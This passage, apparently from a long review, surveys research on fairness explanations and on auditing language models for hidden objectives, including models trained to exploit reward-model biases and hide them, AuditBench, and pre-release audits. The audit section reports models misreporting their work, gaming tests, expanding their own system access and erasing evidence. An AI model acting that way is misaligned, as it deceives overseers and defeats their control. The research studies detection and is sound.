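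They also question the moral assumption behind the practice. Ignoring the group is fair only if the remaining differences between people reflect their own choices. If the differences come from past injustice, a model that ignores the group passes that injustice on. Repairs based on the same assumption can do harm. For example, hate speech uses different language depending on the target, and a detector that isn't allowed to account for this may fit the largest group best.

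Explanations themselves can be unfair. An explanation method may match the model less closely for one group than for another, so members of the first group get worse information about their own cases. Advice to rejected applicants can also differ between groups, for instance if applicants in one group typically need a much larger raise to qualify. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues that researchers should study such differences as a separate field, because tests of the model's decisions don't detect them. It also holds that post hoc methods with only black-box access can't reliably certify that a model is fair. An audited company can supply explanations that hide bias, so an auditor needs evidence that the company did not prepare.

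### Which explanations make people see unfairness

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) asked 160 online workers to judge a model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. The researchers trained the model on the Broward County data behind the dispute over COMPAS and included race as an input. Half of the participants judged this model, and the other half judged a version trained on data altered to reduce racial bias. The altered data lowered the weight on being African American from 0.177 to −0.036 and left accuracy at about 67%.

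Each participant judged six defendants. For two of them, changing the defendant's race would have changed the original model's prediction. Such cases were rare, with only 23 in the test data, and the model was nearly undecided about all of them. After seeing the prediction and an explanation, participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the software had made the prediction fairly. Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation:

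- *Influence*: how strongly each feature counts for or against reoffending in the model as a whole.
- *Demographic*: for each feature, the share of similar people in the training data who had the predicted outcome.
- *Sensitivity*: which changes to this defendant's features would have changed the prediction.
- *Case-based*: how many people with the same features in the training data had the predicted outcome.

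Participants gave lower ratings to the model trained on the original data and to predictions that depended on the defendant's race. The difference in ratings between race-dependent predictions and the rest was larger with explanations of the individual case than with explanations of the whole model. Of the contrasts between these two types of explanation, the clearest was between sensitivity and influence explanations ($p = 0.02$).

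Sensitivity explanations worked well because they stated outright that a white defendant with the same record would have received a different prediction. Each explanation reported the result of changing the defendant's race and rerunning the model, and participants received it without having to ask.

Participants' reactions depended on what they already believed. About a third considered it fair or neutral to use race in predicting crime. This group did not rate the original model as less fair than the altered one, and was not troubled to learn that race had decided a case. People who already trusted machine learning rated predictions as even fairer when they saw explanations of the whole model.

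These ratings therefore mix what people noticed with what they think is right. If an audit asks reviewers "Is this fair?", two reviewers who understand the model equally well may disagree. It is better to ask a question with a known answer, such as whether the prediction would change if the defendant were white. The study also had no group without explanations, so it compares the four kinds of explanation with each other but doesn't measure whether any of them is better than none.

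### When people act on what they see

A reviewer who suspects bias may overrule the model. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) tests whether this makes decisions fairer. In the study, 600 people read 14 short biographies and judged whether each described a professor or a teacher. An AI recommended an answer for each biography, and participants earned a bonus for accuracy.

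The researchers built two simple models with separate vocabularies. One used words related to the jobs, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other used words that predict gender, such as "husband" and "wife", but also "dance" and "engineering". The researchers then chose biographies on which the two models agreed. One group of participants saw the job-related words highlighted, another saw the gendered words highlighted, and a third saw only the recommendations. All of the groups received the same recommendations, in which the AI misclassified three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors.

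The highlights changed which recommendations participants rejected but did not make participants more accurate. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that people who saw gendered words highlighted were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule the AI than people who saw job-related words highlighted. They tended to overrule stereotyped recommendations, whether right or wrong.

This reduced the difference in error rates between men and women. Invented figures show how that can happen without anybody getting better at the task:

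| Error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Women professors taken for teachers | 60% | 50% |
| Men professors taken for teachers | 20% | 30% |
| Men teachers taken for professors | 60% | 50% |
| Women teachers taken for professors | 20% | 30% |

If the four groups are the same size, the overall error rate is 40% in both columns. But the gap between women and men falls from 40 points to 20 for each kind of mistake, because participants now make more of the mistakes that used to be rare. An experimenter who reported only the gap would conclude that the explanations had helped people find biased recommendations.

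Job-related highlights had the opposite effect. Participants accepted more stereotyped recommendations, and the gap in error rates grew. They also considered this model fairer, although both models made identical recommendations. This resembles the bank that uses only postcodes, and it matters outside the laboratory. Schoeffer and colleagues cite earlier work in which a classifier still misidentified women's occupations more often than men's after researchers had removed pronouns and other explicit signs of gender.

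*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that explanations helped people detect bias when the model used the protected attribute but not when it used a proxy. Telling people how the proxy was related to the attribute helped them recognize the unfairness. For the bank, that would mean giving the reviewer a table relating postcodes to groups along with the attribution.

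### Hiring bias missing from the written reasoning

When a language model screens job applications and writes out its reasons, searching those reasons for signs of bias isn't enough. Karvonen and Marks (2025) showed why in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They had models, including the then-current GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, decide which applicants to interview, and compared the results by race and gender.

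In simple tests, an instruction to avoid discrimination removed the bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, favoring Black applicants over white ones and women over men. The models could also infer applicants' race from the college they attended, so removing names from applications would not have solved the problem.

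The chains of thought gave no sign of the bias. This is the same failure as in the hint tests, but with stakes closer to real life. An effect of this size is also hard to notice by reading individual transcripts. If a model selects 62% of one group for interviews and 50% of another, equally qualified group, most applicants would get the same answer whichever group they belonged to. The model can cite real strengths and weaknesses in each transcript. The difference appears only in the selection rates, and an auditor with about 265 applications per group would have an 80% chance of detecting it.

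The model's internals were useful for repairing the bias. Karvonen and Marks found directions in the activations that corresponded to race and gender, and neutralized them while the model was running. They confirmed that this worked by measuring the interview rates again. The remaining differences were typically under 1% and always below 2.5%, with little loss of performance.

### An audit of planted biases in clinical answers

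In hiring, the researchers knew which attributes to compare. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, tested whether an auditor can find a bias without being told which patients it affects. The paper is mainly about how to build realistic test models, but it includes an audit of 163 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, each with one planted bias. The researchers had trained these versions to choose certain answers to multiple-choice medical questions:

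| Patient | Planted bias | Versions audited | Biased answers whose reasoning used the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | Low-intensity medication or dosing | 61 | 79% |
| Woman | Diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis | 59 | 44% |
| Aged 19, 23 or 28 | Aggressive treatment | 43 | 9% |

The researchers trained the model only on its choice of answer, so any explanation it wrote when asked to think step by step relied on what it had learned before this training. A second language model then judged whether each explanation used the patient's race, sex or age.

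The auditor was also a language model, Gemma-4-31B. The researchers told it that the medical model might or might not be biased, and showed it ten answers. Three were about patients of the affected kind, two were about similar questions for other patients, and five were about general medical questions. The researchers chose answers with similar accuracy in each set, since otherwise the auditor could have found the bias from what the wrong answers had in common. The auditor could then write its own clinical cases and question the model for up to 15 turns. A judge scored the auditor's conclusion from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the true bias.

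The auditor did best on race, then sex, then age, the same order as in the last column of the table. Audited versions that mentioned the attribute more often in their reasoning were easier to audit, with a rank correlation of 0.79, though other differences between the three biases may have contributed. An auditor who relies on the written reasoning will find some kinds of discrimination much more easily than others, and cannot tell which kind is present from a transcript with no sign of discrimination.

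One version chose the lowest dose for a 35-year-old Asian man and explained that genetic differences might affect his metabolism. That can be a legitimate consideration for some drugs. Even with the reason stated, an auditor can recognize it as a bias only by knowing whether the consideration applies to this drug, or by seeing the model give the same reason for a drug where it doesn't apply.

In some runs the auditor could also use one of three tools that work on the model's internals. *Honesty steering* adds a direction associated with honest statements to the model's activations and shows how the reply changes. The *Jacobian lens* lists words that the activations push the model toward. *Sparse autoencoders* supply features that the researchers had relabeled using clinical notes.

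All three tools helped with the race bias. In the case of the 35-year-old man, the lens produced words such as "Asians", "ethnicity", "minimal" and "smaller", and the auditor identified underdosing and scored 4.44. Without the lens, it had described only unsound medical decisions in general and scored 3.44. For the age bias, however, steering lowered the average score by 0.21. In one example, the steered model's output included lithium, a drug that wasn't in the case. The auditor suspected a shortcut from bipolar disorder to lithium, pursued the idea for an entire run, and scored 1.00 instead of 3.11.

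The scores may overstate the auditor's ability. Without steering, it scored 3.11 on that model by noticing a tendency toward the most aggressive treatment. That finding is incomplete for a discrimination audit, which mainly needs to identify the patients the model treats differently. All 163 versions had a planted bias, so the results don't show how often the auditor would report bias in a model that has none.

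A real discrimination audit has an advantage that this auditor lacked, because the law supplies a list of attributes to check. Wang and colleagues counted the race and age biases as successfully planted if the model gave the biased answer to at least 60% of questions about the affected patients and to at most 30% of questions about others. Suppose an auditor writes 50 cases, changes only the patient's age and compares the answers. The standard error of the difference is at most about

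$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{50} + \frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{50}} = 0.095,$$

so a difference of 30 points would be more than three times the standard error. This direct comparison needs no access to the model's internals. The auditor in the experiment could have made it for several attributes, but used only 3.4 of its 15 turns on average when it had no tools.

The auditor has to ask questions whose answers the bias could affect. Changing the patient's sex reveals nothing about the arthritis bias if rheumatoid arthritis isn't one of the possible answers. An explanation could help by suggesting which decisions to test. To measure how much it helps, an experimenter would give every auditor the list of protected attributes and enough turns to compare them, give only some of them explanations, and see whether those auditors find more biases.

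### What a rejected applicant can contest

A person refused a loan can't run such comparisons. In 2016, when the European Union was introducing new rules on automated decisions, Lipton pointed out that nobody had settled what form a "right to explanation" would take or how anyone could prove an explanation correct. He proposed that an explanation used to contest a decision must present clear reasoning based on claims that could be shown to be false, and that there must be a way to challenge those claims and change the decision if they are false.

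A bank's explanation that "we refused your application because of your overall risk profile" fails because no fact could contradict it. "We refused it because you missed two payments last year, and we would have approved it if you had missed none" meets the first condition because the applicant can produce bank statements and a court can have the model run again with the corrected figure. It meets the second condition only if the bank must then reconsider.

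The Court of Justice of the European Union came close to this standard in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court ruled that under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. She had to be able to understand the explanation, so a complex formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be sufficient.

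Anyone with access to a model can test a statement about what would have changed its decision. To produce such a statement, a company would have to run the model on changed inputs. If the model is a language model, the company can't rely on asking it directly, because Mayne and colleagues found such self-reports unreliable.

The Court also linked the explanation to the customer's right under the same law to express her view and contest the decision, which partly meets Lipton's second condition. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

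Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems, including many used for credit scoring and recruitment, a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output, whereas the privacy right is aimed at automated decisions. The organization using the system must give clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

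This is weaker than Lipton's standard. An employer might try to comply by writing that a ranking tool contributed to the shortlist and that relevant experience was the main element, which would give the applicant little to disprove. Article 86 also doesn't give the applicant a right to have the decision changed, so they have to rely on other laws for that.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for this group. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, so lawyers may disagree about whether it is postponed too.

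Neither right would expose the bank that lends only in the north of the city. The bank could truthfully tell a rejected applicant from group B that she would have been approved at a northern address. She could check the claim and correct the bank if it had her address wrong. But the explanation would not reveal that the bank approves 80% of one group and 20% of the other, because those rates depend on its decisions about other applicants.

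## Auditing language models for hidden behaviors

Unlike someone checking for discrimination, an auditor examining a chatbot before release has no legal list of what to look for. Training may have taught the model almost any unwanted behavior, and ordinary tests may not reveal it. Developers hope that tools for reading a model's internals will narrow the search.

Researchers use *auditing games* to test whether auditors can find a model's hidden behaviors. One group trains a model to have a particular fault. Auditors who don't know the fault investigate the model and write a report, which the first group checks against the actual fault. To measure how much a tool helps, researchers give it to only some of the auditors and compare their results with the others'.

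### A model trained to please its graders

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, built a target from Claude 3.5 Haiku that several later studies reused. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that scores replies and has learned to imitate human judgments. The target's hidden objective was to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly, even if users would not want it. The researchers created it in three steps:

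1. *Teach false facts.* They trained the model on invented documents, such as paper abstracts, company memos and a food blog. These described 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, according to a fictional Oxford study. For example, reward models were said to favor recipes with chocolate and to penalize advice to see a doctor.
2. *Reward the behavior.* They trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and kept the other five out of this stage.
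3. *Hide the objective.* One of the biases was that reward models give very low scores to replies admitting that training flaws affect a model's behavior. The researchers also trained the model against attempts to make it reveal the objective.

The five biases left out of step 2 show whether the model learned an objective or only 47 separate habits. After training, the model exploited those five more often too. In another test, the researchers gave it several news articles, one of which reported that reward models favor code blocks, and asked about a different article. The model sometimes put a pointless code block in its answer. It picked up new biases more readily when the article attributed them to reward models than to, say, mathematicians. A correct audit therefore had to find the common cause of the odd behaviors.

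### What the four teams found

The auditors had about a day to explore the model. They were then supposed to explain one odd behavior, ending poems with a stanza about the poem itself, and to list others with the same cause. To pass, a team had to attribute the behavior to known reward-model biases and identify more than 90% of those biases.

| Team | Access | What led to the answer | Hours elapsed | Researcher-hours |
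|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights, training data, SAEs | An SAE feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model weights, training data, SAEs | Replies the team had begun for the model, then an SAE feature | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Model weights, training data, no SAEs | Replies the team had begun for the model, then a keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Nothing | 14+ | 70+ |

The first three teams succeeded by finding the invented documents, which were about 450 of the 4.5 million texts in the collection (0.01%). Once a team had seen one, it could get the full list of biases by searching the data or asking the model about the Oxford study.

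Team 1's researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the SAE features that were active on it. After almost 200 features, the researcher found one whose most typical texts were about reward-model biases.

Team 3 wrote the beginning of the model's reply to read like private notes and let the model continue. In hundreds of continuations, reward models and an Oxford study kept coming up. The team was about to search for these terms when it found the documents by accident, through a fictional name that appeared in two kinds of training data.

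Team 4, made up of researchers from outside Anthropic, never found the cause and identified fewer than 15% of the behaviors. Team 3 had the model's weights but never used them, so the main difference in access between these two teams was the training data. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a plain-language account of the game, describes access to the training data as crucial. However, the teams also differed in size and background.

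The 1.5 hours in the table make SAEs look faster than they were, because that time is the fastest individual result from a larger team. The researchers had planned only one team with SAEs. One member, working from New York, found the documents before most of the Californian members were awake, so the researchers split the team and put that member in Team 1. The rest of the team had the same tools and needed 31 researcher-hours, three times as many as the team without SAEs.

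### Did the SAEs reveal anything hidden?

Marks and colleagues first thought that the SAE had extracted knowledge that prompting the model would not bring out. They then tried semantic search, in which a small separate model ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. With Team 1's sentence as the query, one of the invented documents ranked 20th. Semantic search doesn't use the audited model, so this result can't come from knowledge hidden in that model. The search also takes much less compute than the SAE.

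SAEs did provide evidence that the search could not. If an auditor notices chocolate in an omelette recipe and searches the training data for similar texts, the results are only more recipes. But the features active while the model wrote such a recipe included one for reward-model biases. Over 100 ordinary questions, 83 features were also active at more than 90% of the markers that open the model's turn, and two of them concerned reward-model biases.

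But by this point the researchers knew what they were looking for, and they acknowledge that a blind auditor might not have tried the same inputs. They thought to check the turn marker only after seeing a bias feature active there.

They also strengthened and weakened features to see whether the output changed. According to Anthropic's account, the bias features caused the model to add chocolate. The paper is more cautious, reporting that large changes to these features affected the biased outputs, but that for some biases, strengthening the feature made the biased output less likely, which the researchers could not explain.

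### Replacing the human auditors

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore had language models do the auditing. One agent investigated the target from the 2025 game. Another wrote new tests for models, and 88% of its tests measured what they were supposed to. A third held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found 7 of 10 planted behaviors.

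The results Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report add to the doubts about SAEs. The investigating agent could succeed with an SAE trained on data that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained on other data. We would expect this if the SAE mostly helped the agent search for those documents. A developer can train an SAE on a model's own training data, but that won't help in the same way if no document describes the fault.

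In *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models*, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) used a smaller test. They trained models to hint at a secret word without saying it, and compared black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, with white-box tools, which read or change its internals. Other researchers have since used such models to test natural-language autoencoders. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied autoencoders trained for four ordinary models to copies of those models with the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow". The autoencoders' descriptions contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of the positions in the text.

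As with activation oracles, the describing model may reconstruct the hints in the text and infer the secret word itself. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced this problem by subtracting the original model's activation from the secret-keeping model's and describing the difference. If both models have processed the same text, this removes most of what the text alone contributes. The descriptions still revealed the secret word for most of the models.

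These tests are much easier than a real audit, because the auditor knows that there is a secret and that it is a single word.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a larger test with 14 behaviors. They include flattering the user, deferring to users who are wrong, inventing citations about AI safety, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The researchers planted each behavior in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, in two ways:

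- *Demonstrations.* They trained the model on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behavior.
- *Documents.* They trained it on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had shown the behavior.

They then trained the models not to confess. The milder method (supervised fine-tuning) used only examples of replies that didn't reveal the behavior, while the stricter one (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) also penalized replies that confessed. Before this step, according to Sheshadri and colleagues, models trained on documents confessed in about 51% of tests and models trained on demonstrations in about 9%. After the stricter training, the rates were about 2% and 1%. Combining the 14 behaviors with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them gives 56 models.

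The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. A run goes as follows:

1. The researchers tell the agent to identify a planted behavior. It can always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also has one other tool.
2. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent stops and lists ten guesses.
3. Another language model checks whether any of the ten describes the planted behavior.

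The researchers repeated this 16 times for every model and set-up, which makes 11,648 runs.

Three of the black-box tools get text from the model in unusual ways. The agent can write the beginning of the model's reply, have the model write the user's next message, or have it continue plain text outside any conversation. Each also has a version in which a helper model writes many varied prompts and returns all the results. The remaining black-box tool supplies summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program that had already tested the model in 106 scenarios.

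The five white-box tools are SAEs, activation oracles, the logit lens and two kinds of steering. The logit lens converts activations from the middle of the network into likely next words. One steering direction comes from comparing honest with dishonest replies, and the other from comparing prompts that draw out confessions with ordinary prompts.

| Set-up | Runs that found the behavior |
|---|---|
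| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Plain-text continuation, with helper | 58.0% |
| User's next message, with helper | 53.2% |
| Beginning of the reply, with helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three tools made a difference only when a helper model wrote the prompts. Chat alone was enough to find behaviors that appear in almost every conversation, such as flattery.

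White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest targets, the document-trained models with the milder concealment training, where they averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. The standard error of this difference is at most about 3.6 points, so it is probably real for these 14 models but may not hold for other behaviors. On demonstration-trained models with the same concealment training, the two rates were within a point of each other. With the stricter concealment training, white-box tools did worse than chat alone, by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 on demonstration-trained ones.

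The success of the best black-box tool, plain-text continuation with a helper, also depended on how the researchers had planted the behavior. It found 86.6% and 82.6% of the behaviors in the two groups of document-trained models, but its overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of only about 31% on the others. The tool asks a model to continue the kind of text used in document training, so it may simply be getting the model to reproduce its training documents. On the hardest group, the demonstration-trained models with the stricter concealment training, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

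These figures count only correct detections. Every model has a planted behavior, and an agent isn't penalized if nine of its ten guesses are wrong, so the figures don't show how often the same agent would report a hidden behavior in a model that has none.

### A case where sparse autoencoders helped

One of the planted behaviors is skepticism about AI regulation, which the model expresses only when it discusses specific legislation. In the easiest group of models, the agent found this behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE.

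The SAE tool ran the model on 50 general prompts and recorded the most active features at each position. Another language model discarded positions where the features had no common theme. The remaining features included those for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. The agent therefore asked the model about AI policy and found that it objected to regulating AI but not other fields.

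The increase of 44 percentage points is about three times its standard error, so the SAE almost certainly helped with this model. But other tools did better:

| Tool | Successful runs of 16 |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 1 |
| SAE | 8 |
| Activation oracle | 14 |
| Beginning of the reply, with helper | 15 |
| Plain-text continuation, with helper | 15 |

Adding an SAE would help a developer who could only chat with the model, but a developer who already had a helper model writing prompts would do worse by switching to the SAE. The experiment doesn't test whether using both is better.

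Sheshadri and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, and found that SAEs helped little on average in any of the four groups. This model was also one of 12 they had used while developing the tools. All 12 had the milder concealment training, which may partly explain why white-box tools did better on models with that training.

None of the white-box tools helped reveal that one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. But when the helper had the model write users' messages, some of the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated users from different companies, and found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

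### The tool-to-agent gap

Full runs are expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues first tested each tool by itself. They gave its output to a language model that knew the planted behavior and asked whether the output contained information about that behavior. Some tools that did well on this test did not improve the agent's results. The researchers call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and found three causes.

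Agents often use the tool badly or not at all. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation without a helper, the agent never tried it. When agents could write the beginning of the model's reply, they often chose words the model would probably have used anyway. The helper solves much of this problem by producing varied prompts, so the agent doesn't have to think of them.

Tools can also distract agents from approaches that would have worked. Models steered toward honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and agents spent time investigating them. This lowered the success rate by 11 points on the easiest group of models. Petri's summaries helped with some behaviors and hurt with others. With them, agents recognized deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone, but recognized a concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Agents that read the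 summaries asked about a third as many questions as agents without them, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to follow up Petri's ideas, such as self-preservation.

Finally, an agent can have the right evidence and still not understand what it means. One model cheated at impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The SAE showed a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Another model became increasingly enthusiastic as conversations went on. Petri's summaries described this, but agents mistook it for flattery.

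The language model that judged a tool's output had an easier task than the agent because it only had to recognize the answer. Researchers who knew about a hospital tag had the same advantage over engineers who didn't. An experimenter therefore has to measure the auditor's conclusions to find out whether a tool helps an audit.

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the gap might be smaller for a more capable agent than Claude Haiku 4.5. They also had to add several stages of filtering to the output of SAEs and activation oracles, which was otherwise too long and noisy for agents.

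### Comparing a model with an earlier version

An auditor who has the model from before the suspicious training can use model diffing to look for what changed. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tests two such methods on AuditBench.

The white-box method starts from the difference between the two models' weights. Any such matrix can be written as a sum of simple patterns,

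$$W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}} = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top,$$

where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are vectors of length 1 and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of each pattern. The method keeps only the strongest pattern, on the assumption that the planted behavior is concentrated there. This worked substantially better than previous methods on the document-trained models, so one pattern must have contained much of the behavior. On the demonstration-trained models it did little better than the baseline.

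The black-box method compares the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next word and exaggerates the difference. This can bring out words connected with the hidden behavior that might otherwise be too unlikely to appear in replies. The method did as well as the weight-based one. It also worked without the earlier model, by comparing the audited model with a version that had a safety prompt. It is therefore practical for auditors who lack access to the weights but can get the model's word probabilities.

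AuditBench may favor both methods because its models differ from the original only by a short round of training on one behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues note that such training leaves a small, readable trace. A real model's faults may come from many parts of a much longer training process.

### Natural-language autoencoders in the 2025 game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the model that tries to please reward models. They used an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no information about the original game. They trained a natural-language autoencoder and an SAE on general text that excluded the invented documents, so neither tool could simply lead the agent to them.

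The agent had to discover that the model had learned about documented reward-model biases and was exploiting them. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents without access to the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs with the autoencoder and in less than 3% without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and then read descriptions of the model's activations that identified the behavior as a known reward-model bias.

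This is an improvement of roughly ten percentage points on a task that the human team without training data did not solve. More than five in six runs still failed.

The successful descriptions may not have come from the activations. The describing model started as a copy of the target, so it had also learned about the Oxford study. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that when models are trained to describe activations, their descriptions often reflect what the models themselves have learned. However, an autoencoder trained on a later layer named specific biases but never mentioned reward models. It should have learned the same facts from the documents, so the choice of activation clearly mattered. An auditor who only needs a lead may not care where it comes from, as long as there is another way to check it.

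The grading may also have favored the autoencoder. The researchers found that the rubric from Bricken and colleagues gave too little credit to agents that relied on evidence from the model's internals, so they added a clause to fix this. The change was reasonable, because an agent without training data could hardly win otherwise. But an agent that can only chat with the model can't offer that kind of evidence, so some of the difference between the agents may come from what the rubric accepted as proof.

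When agents could search all the training data, the autoencoder again raised their success rate. The autoencoder made no difference when they could search only the general text in which the researchers had hidden the documents, because a search for "reward model" found those documents almost immediately. Agents did better with this smaller collection than with all the data. They tended to assume that the fault came from the later stages of training, and when they had data from those stages, they mainly searched it.

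The autoencoder did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviors that agents found, but it helped them connect the behaviors to their cause. The SAE did not reliably help with any combination of tools.

Bazzani and Mossing asked whether an auditor learns more from such descriptions than from the text. They had the small model Qwen3-8B work out a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of a student writing in English. For almost all of the 32 ways they worded the questions, it was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone. Someone auditing a small model could therefore have a stronger model read the text. This isn't possible if the audited model is the strongest one available, which is when developers most need the tools.

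Another of their tests is closer to a real audit. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B a clerical task that it could not complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it made up a result without disclosing that it had. Some descriptions of its activations contained phrases such as "mock license records". But results varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use this test to compare versions of the autoencoder.

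They also tested whether the descriptions show that a misleading hint caused a wrong answer. They found that better training methods did not improve results on this test, and they connect this finding with the CHIVE experiments, where such tools did not help predict the effects of edits.

### Audits before release

Anthropic uses natural-language autoencoders when it audits its models. The most convincing example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concerns an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one conversation, it replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". They suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into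 English but left the replies in the original language, and they then found such examples in the training data.

In another test, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model answered 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. They also referred to deception, but only at the position where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the conflict rather than planned to deceive anyone. A separate method that traces the influence of SAE features confirmed that the model had calculated 491 beforehand and relied on its own result more than on the tool's.

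Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a task, but it used one and added a line to its script stating that it had not. The descriptions of its activations referred to a grader that this line might mislead. Bazzani and Mossing report a more serious incident, in which an early version of the same model found a way to give itself more access to a computer system and then removed the evidence. The descriptions presented the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers used the tool that produced these descriptions to find cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the reply mentioned.

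Anthropic also uses the tool to estimate how often a model recognizes a test without saying so, because recognizing a test may lead the model to behave better than it would in normal use. Anthropic reports signs of recognition in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions during coding, on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations on its website.

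Nobody can check these figures directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether they change as they should. The measured rate was higher for tests than for real use. It rose when the researchers steered the model toward treating a conversation as a test, and fell when they steered it the other way. It fell or stayed the same when they made the test prompts more realistic. They conclude that the measure is good for comparing tests but not for estimating how strongly a model suspects one. In a blackmail scenario, the measured rate was lower than the rate at which the model openly identified the scenario as a test, probably because the researchers sampled only 50 positions from very long replies.

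This sampling is necessary because the tool writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every position is impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried describing average activations over many positions instead. Averaging over moderately long stretches made invented results easier to detect, because signs of them appeared throughout the invented passage. But it made secret words harder to detect, because signs of those were concentrated at the start of the model's reply.

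Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes in the descriptions, give little weight to single details, and try to confirm findings by other means before relying on them. The language-switching case meets this standard because the faulty training data exists whether or not the descriptions were accurate. The claim that a model was trying to avoid detection is harder to confirm.

None of these cases shows that the tool improves auditing, because no comparison group worked on the same problems without it. In the earlier experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, older Claude models could often guess the causes of such behaviors from a description alone.

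In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's auditing process as a whole. They trained three models to sabotage the company, but did not train them to hide it. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three and did not flag either of two harmless models. The harmless models provide a check for false alarms, which AuditBench lacks, but five models are too few for a reliable error rate. The researchers limit their conclusion to models that sabotage openly.

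## Whether planted faults make a fair test

Most auditing results so far come from faults that researchers planted, because nobody knows the right answer for other faults. A tool that finds planted faults will help with real models only if planted and natural faults look similar inside the model. Planting can leave traces that make a fault too easy to find, or it can damage the model so that a good tool fails.

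### Traces of narrow training

Researchers usually plant a fault by fine-tuning an existing model on thousands of texts about one subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that this changes the model's activations even on unrelated text. They took 33 fine-tuned models, ran each one and its original on 10,000 ordinary texts, and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

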